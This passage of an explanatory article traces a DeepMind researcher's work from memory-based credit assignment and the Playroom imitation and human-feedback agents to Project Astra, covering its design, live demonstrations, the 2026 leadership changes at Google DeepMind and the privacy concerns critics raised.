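V is the reward the agent now expects, w(t) is the share of the read that fell on the memory from time t, and α is a discount for the jump, set to 0.9 in one of the experiments. If the agent expects 10 points and half of the read falls on one moment, the algorithm adds 4.5 points to the reward at that moment, however long ago it was. The agent then learns from the adjusted rewards in the ordinary way. The algorithm leaves out very recent memories because normal discounting works well enough for them.

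In one test, the agent had to pick up a key, collect apples, and then use the key to open a door and reach a reward. Only the agent with value transport learned to pick up the key reliably. When the researchers made the apple reward nearly constant, even an LSTM agent with no discounting could learn the task, which supports their explanation that noise had made it hard to learn.

The agent must sometimes pick up the key by accident before the method has anything to credit. The method can also credit the wrong moments. On a set of ordinary tasks that need no long-range credit, the agent mostly did as well with value transport as without it, but did slightly worse on one. Hung and colleagues called the algorithm heuristic and acknowledged that it learns slowly, whereas people sometimes grasp a distant cause at once.

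### The playroom

A programmer can write down a reward for all these tasks, but not for most requests between people. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example "Put the ball close to the box". Putting the ball inside the box might get it as close as possible, but the speaker probably wants it beside the box.

Asking people to judge the agent instead provides little useful feedback at first, because an untrained agent rarely succeeds. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, someone has to watch about a thousand failures before there is any good behaviour to distinguish from the bad. Abramson, Ahuja, Barr and colleagues (2020) therefore started with imitation learning in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* and left human feedback for later.

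They built the Playroom, a simulated set of rooms with toys, furniture and shelves in random arrangements. A person or an agent controls a virtual robot that can move, look around, pick things up and exchange typed messages. The agent sees a 96-by-72-pixel colour image, acts 15 times a second and has a vocabulary of about 550 words.

The training data came from two-minute games between two people. The "setter" received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", looked around the room and made up a specific request, which the "solver" had to carry out. In one game the setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver found a blue keyboard there and lifted it, which met the request as worded. The team collected 610,608 games, about two years of interaction, in which setters produced 320,144 different utterances.

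The simplest form of imitation, behavioural cloning, trains the network to give a high probability to whatever the person did next. The agent only learns what to do in situations that people got into, so after one mistake it may be in a situation no person encountered, where it is likely to make another. In the worst case, the loss from these mistakes grows with the square of the length of the task.

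Abramson and his co-authors added a learned reward to bring the agent back on course. A second network, the discriminator, takes short stretches of play and estimates the probability D that they come from a person. The agent receives a reward of −ln(1 − D) at each step, which is 2.3 when D = 0.9 and 0.1 when D = 0.1. Unlike cloning, this lets the agent practise in situations that its own actions create. The agent also learned the setter's role, so two copies could play together without a person. In half of the solver's practice games, the simulator replayed a human setter's actions.

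Two auxiliary training tasks helped the network connect words with images. One was to determine whether an instruction and an image came from the same game, and the other was to determine whether a named coloured object was in view.

People then watched recordings of the solvers and judged whether each had done what the setter asked:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning alone | 20% |
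| With the auxiliary exercises | 37% |
| With the learned reward as well | 47% |
| With replayed human setters as well | 57% |
| Human solvers | over 90% |

In live games with people, the full agent succeeded 59% of the time. Versions without vision or without language succeeded less than 5% of the time, so the agent's success depended on both. Agents could also combine ideas they had learned separately. One trained without any games that had an orange duck in the room could lift an orange duck almost as reliably as one trained on every game.

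The agents with the learned reward were worse than the clones at predicting what a person would do next, but better at the tasks. Accuracy at imitation was therefore a poor guide to usefulness. Abramson and colleagues also pointed out that imitation copies people's clumsiness and spelling mistakes along with their skill.

### Marks for progress and error

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes the next agent, which also learned by imitation but in a larger simulated house called the Playhouse. It succeeded in 75% of its interactions with people who were not trying to make it fail. DeepMind (2021) described the agent's behaviour as a starting point to refine with human feedback.

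*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022) describes that refinement. Wayne and Lillicrap were again the effort leads. People watched recorded sessions and marked the moments when the solver got closer to its goal or further from it. For the request "Take the tissue roll and put it on the bathtub", picking up the roll earned a positive mark and dropping it on the floor a negative one. The raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 sessions, an average of 14 per five-minute session.

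Developers of language models usually ask people which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Two free-form sessions in a house have different rooms, requests and conversations, so a choice between them means little. The team compared moments within one session instead. A network assigns a score U to everything that has happened up to a given time, and the probability that a person prefers a later moment t₂ to an earlier t₁ is modelled as

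P(t₂ better than t₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(t₂) − U(t₁))))

If the score rises by 2, the probability is 88%. Training raises the later score when all the marks between the two moments are positive, lowers it when they are all negative, and skips pairs with mixed marks. The team also made artificial failures by swapping in instructions or replies from other sessions, to keep the network from giving good scores to behaviour unrelated to the request.

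The agent's reward at each step is the change in score, U(t+1) − U(t). The agent first learned by imitation alone, then by imitation and reinforcement learning together, while the simulator replayed human setters from the recordings. A replayed setter cannot answer questions, so the agent got little practice in real conversation.

In live sessions the new agent succeeded 89% of the time, which was 93% of the human rate. The 2021 agent's rate was about 14 points lower, at 75%, but it was measured in a separate test and may not be comparable. On one automatic test, in which the agent had to put one object next to another, the success rate was roughly twice that achieved with further imitation. The gains were much smaller for answering questions than for movement.

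The team also used the Standardised Test Suite from *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), in which each agent starts from the same recorded situations and people judge how it continues. Their version used 162 situations chosen from sessions in which setters had tried to challenge the agent. The agent trained on feedback beat an imitator with more than twice as many parameters. Agents trained on rewards written by programmers did well on the automatic tests those rewards came from, but poorly in these more natural situations. This is good evidence that the human marks contained information the programmed rewards lacked.

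### The limits of a toy house

A house full of toys is a narrow setting for testing general instructions. Abramson and colleagues argued in 2020 that simulation let them study vision, movement and language together without the trouble of robot hardware, and they called real-world use the obvious next step. The 2022 paper suggests that the scoring method could apply to any recording where people can recognise progress, perhaps even real-world video. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

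Human data were also expensive. DeepMind says it recorded 25 years of interaction in the Playhouse, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In the 2020 experiments, however, agents improved by a similar amount each time the data doubled. Two years later, the team started from large models already trained on internet data because they expected these to need fewer demonstrations.

The reward model was the least certain part of the system. It learns from behaviour that people have already seen, so its scores may be wrong once the agent acts differently. Raters may also favour steps that look good at the time. If they often mark a certain action as an error, the agent may avoid it even when it is the only way to reach the goal. The team proposed having raters judge longer stretches of behaviour to address this second problem, but acknowledged that this would make feedback scarcer.

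To address the first problem, they repeated the whole cycle. They asked people to have the agent build towers, collected marks on 55,000 sessions, trained a new agent, and then did the same with 66,000 more sessions. Each round improved the agent, and after the second it scored higher than people on tower building. This supports the remedy for one physical task, though it required more than 100,000 extra sessions.

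Later agents at the company moved beyond the single house. DeepMind (2024) worked with eight game studios to train an agent called SIMA on nine commercial video games and four research environments. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) explains that SIMA sees only the screen, not the game's internal state, and uses a keyboard and mouse. Commercial games keep running while an agent chooses an action. Each copy of a game also needs its own graphics processor, so the researchers could not run hundreds or thousands of copies at once, as reinforcement learning often requires.

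Its successor, *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025), uses Google's Gemini, a large model already trained on broad data, the kind of starting point the 2022 team had recommended. Felix Hill, Tim Harley and Duncan Williams, who had worked on the Playroom, are among the paper's authors, but Wayne, Lillicrap and Abramson are not. Wayne's later assistant, Project Astra, had to work in real rooms.

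## Project Astra, his present role and his public views

Project Astra extended the idea of the playroom agents to real rooms and streets. The user points a phone camera at something, or looks at it through prototype glasses, and talks to the assistant about it. In late 2024 Wayne and Praveen Srinivasan led the team, and Bibo Xu was its product manager. In MIT Technology Review's *Google’s new Project Astra could be generative AI’s killer app*, published that December, Wayne said his pitch to his mother was "an AI that has eyes, ears, and a voice" and that would go anywhere with her and help with anything she was doing. He added that it was "not there yet".

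### From a hackathon to a prototype

Wayne described the project's origins in *Project Astra*, a Google DeepMind podcast episode of 20 December 2024 presented by the mathematician Hannah Fry. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Astra came out of a wider effort at the company to build what Wayne called a "proto artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for a machine with the breadth of human ability. Wayne had the more modest goal of building a system good enough to convince technical observers that AGI is achievable. No benchmark score could settle whether Astra has met that goal, because it depends on what those observers find convincing.

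Project Astra started with a two-week hackathon. The first versions took seven seconds to answer and had a limited grasp of their own ability to see and hear.

Srinivasan told MIT Technology Review that the team had hired a cocktail expert to teach them to mix drinks, recorded the conversations and trained the initial model on the recordings. The playroom agents had also learned from recordings of people working together. Google DeepMind's 2024 web page *Project Astra* lists Federico Carnevale, who had worked on training the playroom agents with human feedback, as one of the project's 22 main contributors.

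### Frames, sounds and summaries

The prototype is built around Gemini. A neural network called a vision encoder turns each camera image into numbers that Gemini can process, and an audio encoder does the same for sound. An "agent layer" coordinates these parts and calls Google Search, Google Maps or Lens (Google's tool for identifying things in pictures) when an answer needs outside information.

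The audio encoder feeds Gemini directly, so the system does not have to convert speech to text first. A transcript would lose how the speaker said the words, and Gemini would have to work with any errors in it. Wayne said that direct processing made conversation more natural and handled accents better. By December 2024 the prototype could speak about 20 languages and switch between them mid-conversation.

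Project Astra takes in about one video frame per second and keeps the last ten minutes in detail, together with the sound. The visual record therefore holds about 600 frames. At the rate of 15 images a second used by the playroom agents, it would hold 9,000. The slower rate keeps the record smaller, but Astra can miss something that appears for less than a second.

Google DeepMind says the software keeps its record by continuously encoding video frames, combining video and speech into one timeline of events, and caching information for quick retrieval. In the May 2024 launch video, a woman asked the assistant where she had left her glasses. Its camera had captured them on a desk a few seconds earlier, and it told her where they were.

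A second store covers longer periods. Between sessions, the system summarises what seems relevant, and over time these summaries build up a picture of the user's preferences and history. The ten-minute record keeps everything recent, but the system has to select what is worth keeping in the summaries, as MERLIN did for its memory.

Wayne's team cut the seven-second delay so that the system responded in near real time. They placed its components in the same computer clusters, which reduced the time data spent travelling between them. They also worked on endpoint detection, or recognising when a user has finished speaking, to keep the system from leaving a silence or talking over the user. The prototype also starts preparing a reply while the user is still talking, which saves time if the sentence ends as expected.

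### A visit to the Astra room

A reporter from MIT Technology Review tried the prototype at Google DeepMind's offices in London in December 2024. Xu pointed her phone at a recipe for chicken curry and asked which spices it needed. The assistant named peppercorns, chili powder and cinnamon, but missed turmeric and curry leaves until she told it to look again. It chose a rioja to go with the dish, explained why, and used Search to find the price.

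The memory caused a problem. The assistant greeted Xu in Mandarin because of an instruction from an earlier conversation. It switched to English when she asked, but greeted her in Mandarin again when she moved on to a mock art gallery. Her correction had apparently not replaced the old instruction.

In the gallery, the assistant correctly identified the paintings on the screens as replicas. When the reporter asked how it knew, it began to apologise for a mistake it had not made. Wayne's team acknowledged that the prototype was sometimes unsure whether it could see, although encouragement from the user often helped. It also had trouble in noisy places and when several people were speaking.

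The reporter found the experience "enthralling" when it worked, and a few spoken words could correct most errors. But nothing in the live session matched the moment with the glasses in the launch video. The session also took place on sets the team had built for demonstrations, so it is weak evidence of how well the prototype worked elsewhere. Axios' *Hands on with Project Astra, Google's see-all assistant* (2024) called the prototype a preview of how future assistants might help people navigate the physical world.

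### Choosing when to speak

In December 2024 Wayne's team were already working on an assistant that would offer help without being asked. They also wanted "full-duplex" audio, which would let it listen and speak at the same time. At its developer conference in May 2025, Google showed a version that could speak unprompted. "Astra can choose when to talk based on events it sees," Wayne told The Verge's David Pierce. In *Google’s ‘universal AI assistant’ prototype can now do stuff for you*, Pierce (2025) reports Wayne's example of a student doing homework. The assistant might notice a mistake and point it out straight away, whereas the older version would have waited for the student to finish and ask for a check.

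Deciding when to speak unprompted is harder than answering quickly. An assistant that only answers can speak when the user finishes a sentence, but one that watches continuously has to keep judging whether a remark would be welcome. At one frame a second, an hour of homework contains 3,600 frames, and perhaps only two or three of them justify an interruption, so even a low rate of false alarms would make the assistant a nuisance. Demis Hassabis, then the company's chief executive, called the skill "reading the room" and told Pierce that nobody would use an assistant that kept interrupting when unwanted.

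The new version could also act on the user's behalf, such as by reading a calendar to work out when to leave or searching email for a hotel confirmation number. In a demonstration for Pierce, Xu first had to switch on the feature that let the assistant see her phone's screen. She then asked it to pair a set of headphones with the phone, and it opened the settings and did so. The team wanted to make the first step automatic so that the assistant could keep track of what it could and could not see, a problem that dated back to the hackathon. Google also showed the assistant helping someone repair a bicycle. heise online's report on that demonstration, *For smartphones and glasses*, lists asking a bicycle dealer for spare parts among the future functions.

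Pierce considered the headphone demonstration impressive, but thought the task was about as simple as one could imagine. He thought a truly proactive assistant still required several technical breakthroughs. Wayne himself called Astra "kind of the concept car of a universal AI assistant".

### From the concept car to the showroom

Google has used Astra to try out features for its ordinary products, mainly Gemini Live, the part of the Gemini app for spoken conversation. In a May 2025 post, *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*, the company said it had first explored video understanding, screen sharing and memory in Astra, and had spent the past year adding such abilities to Gemini Live. Users can therefore talk to Gemini Live about what is in front of their camera or on their screen.

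It is less clear whether the newer features had been released. Pierce wrote that some of the team's work on voice output, memory and basic computer use had already reached Gemini and other apps. Google said that it had improved all three, was still collecting feedback from testers, and was working to bring the results to Gemini Live, Search, glasses and the Live API, a service for outside developers. Both accounts can be true if earlier versions had been released and the improved ones had not.

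Glasses suit such an assistant because the user does not have to hold up a phone. Google's *A new look at how Android XR will bring Gemini to glasses* (2025) describes an assistant that shares the wearer's point of view, running on a version of Android made for headsets and glasses. A year later, Google announced a commercial product, built with Samsung and Qualcomm, with frames from Warby Parker and Gentle Monster. Popular Science's *Google’s Android XR smart glasses hope to succeed* (2026) reported that the glasses would ship in the autumn and let a Gemini agent run errands on the wearer's phone. Chowdhry's *Google* (2026) reported that the first models would give spoken help through built-in speakers. Glasses that also show information in the wearer's field of view are a separate category.

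Astra was still a prototype in April 2026, when Google DeepMind offered it only to "a limited number of trusted testers", with a waiting list for others, according to its *Project Astra* page. The page describes an assistant that speaks 24 languages, ignores background conversation and can continue a conversation when the user switches from phone to glasses. If this is accurate, the team has dealt with some of the noise problems it reported in 2024, but the page gives no test results.

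One version, the Visual Interpreter prototype, is for blind people and people with low vision. It describes what comes into view as the camera moves. Wayne had suggested in 2024 that Astra could describe people's surroundings to them, help them learn languages or help them cope with memory difficulties. Google DeepMind developed the prototype with Aira, a service whose human interpreters describe scenes to blind customers. Professionals supervise the tests live, which makes sense because these users may be unable to notice the kind of error that Xu caught in the recipe.

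There is little evidence from later in 2026. In *What Is Google’s Project Astra?*, a personal newsletter for teachers dated 17 September, Ross (2026) refers to Astra as still in development at Google DeepMind.

### His present role

It is unclear whether Wayne still works at Google DeepMind. The latest dated evidence of his position is Pierce's article of 20 May 2025, which calls him a research director. Google's *Listen to our podcast conversation about Project Astra*, from December 2024, gives his title as "director in research". He is also listed among the hundreds of contributors on the 2026 project page, but such lists can include people who have since left the company.

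On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He is a senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

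Several well-known researchers left around this time. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Gemini, moved to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, moved to Anthropic. Nolan does not mention Wayne, but news reports usually name only the most prominent people who leave, so this is not evidence that he stayed.

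The change could affect Astra, which runs on Gemini and supplies features to it. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Google was under pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic and that its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months behind schedule. In Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said his main concern was a clear path to delivering the company's plans for Gemini. This priority might favour work that quickly improves Gemini over longer experiments, but he did not mention Astra in the statement.

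### Privacy and risk

An assistant that records its surroundings also records people who never chose to use it. Maria Liakata, who studies language models at Queen Mary University of London and the Alan Turing Institute, told MIT Technology Review that she was impressed by Astra's ability to recall what it had seen and heard, but worried that people could be monitored without their consent. She also objected that companies were racing to release such products before anyone had agreed on how to evaluate them.

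Google had already faced this problem with Google Glass, its 2013 camera glasses, which many people saw as an invasion of privacy, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Don’t View Google’s Project Astra Through Rose Colored Glasses* (2024). Google announced the end of that project in 2015.

Bodhisattwa Majumder of the Allen Institute for AI was more concerned about secrecy. "We absolutely don't know how Google is doing it," he told MIT Technology Review. He wanted users to be able to see what the system had learned about them, correct its mistakes and remove anything private.

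Wayne answered part of this in a podcast interview released later that month. He said that Astra asks for users' consent and lets them see and delete their recorded data. After a deletion, the system rebuilds all its stored information about that user. Otherwise, because the stored summaries draw on earlier sessions, a fact could remain in a summary after the user had deleted the recording it came from. Wayne also made public the frame rate and the two kinds of memory, but the playroom papers had disclosed far more, including success rates and comparisons between training methods.

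These controls do much less to address Liakata's concern, because only the user has them. A passer-by in view of the camera has no account through which to give consent or ask for deletion. Her concern is more pressing for the version that watches continuously, since it may record people even when the user has asked nothing.

Google's other answer, given to MIT Technology Review, was that trusted users would test its new products for months before release. Dawn Bloxwich, Google's director of responsible development and innovation, said that companies also need to be able to recall a product or switch it off. Google later said it had carried out a large research project on the ethics of advanced assistants. Months of testing should reveal many faults, but the testers have volunteered to use a camera with a memory, so their reactions are weak evidence of how bystanders feel.

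Wayne and Xu also gave an interview to the hosts of the technology podcast The Next Wave, who had visited the London office. The show notes for the episode, *Google Flew Me To London To Test Project Astra*, list privacy among the topics and include a remark that the researchers were not yet focused on making money from Astra.

In the published accounts of these interviews, Wayne does not discuss catastrophic risks from AI, alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) or how governments should regulate the technology. His remark about a "proto" AGI is about whether AGI is achievable, not how dangerous it would be.
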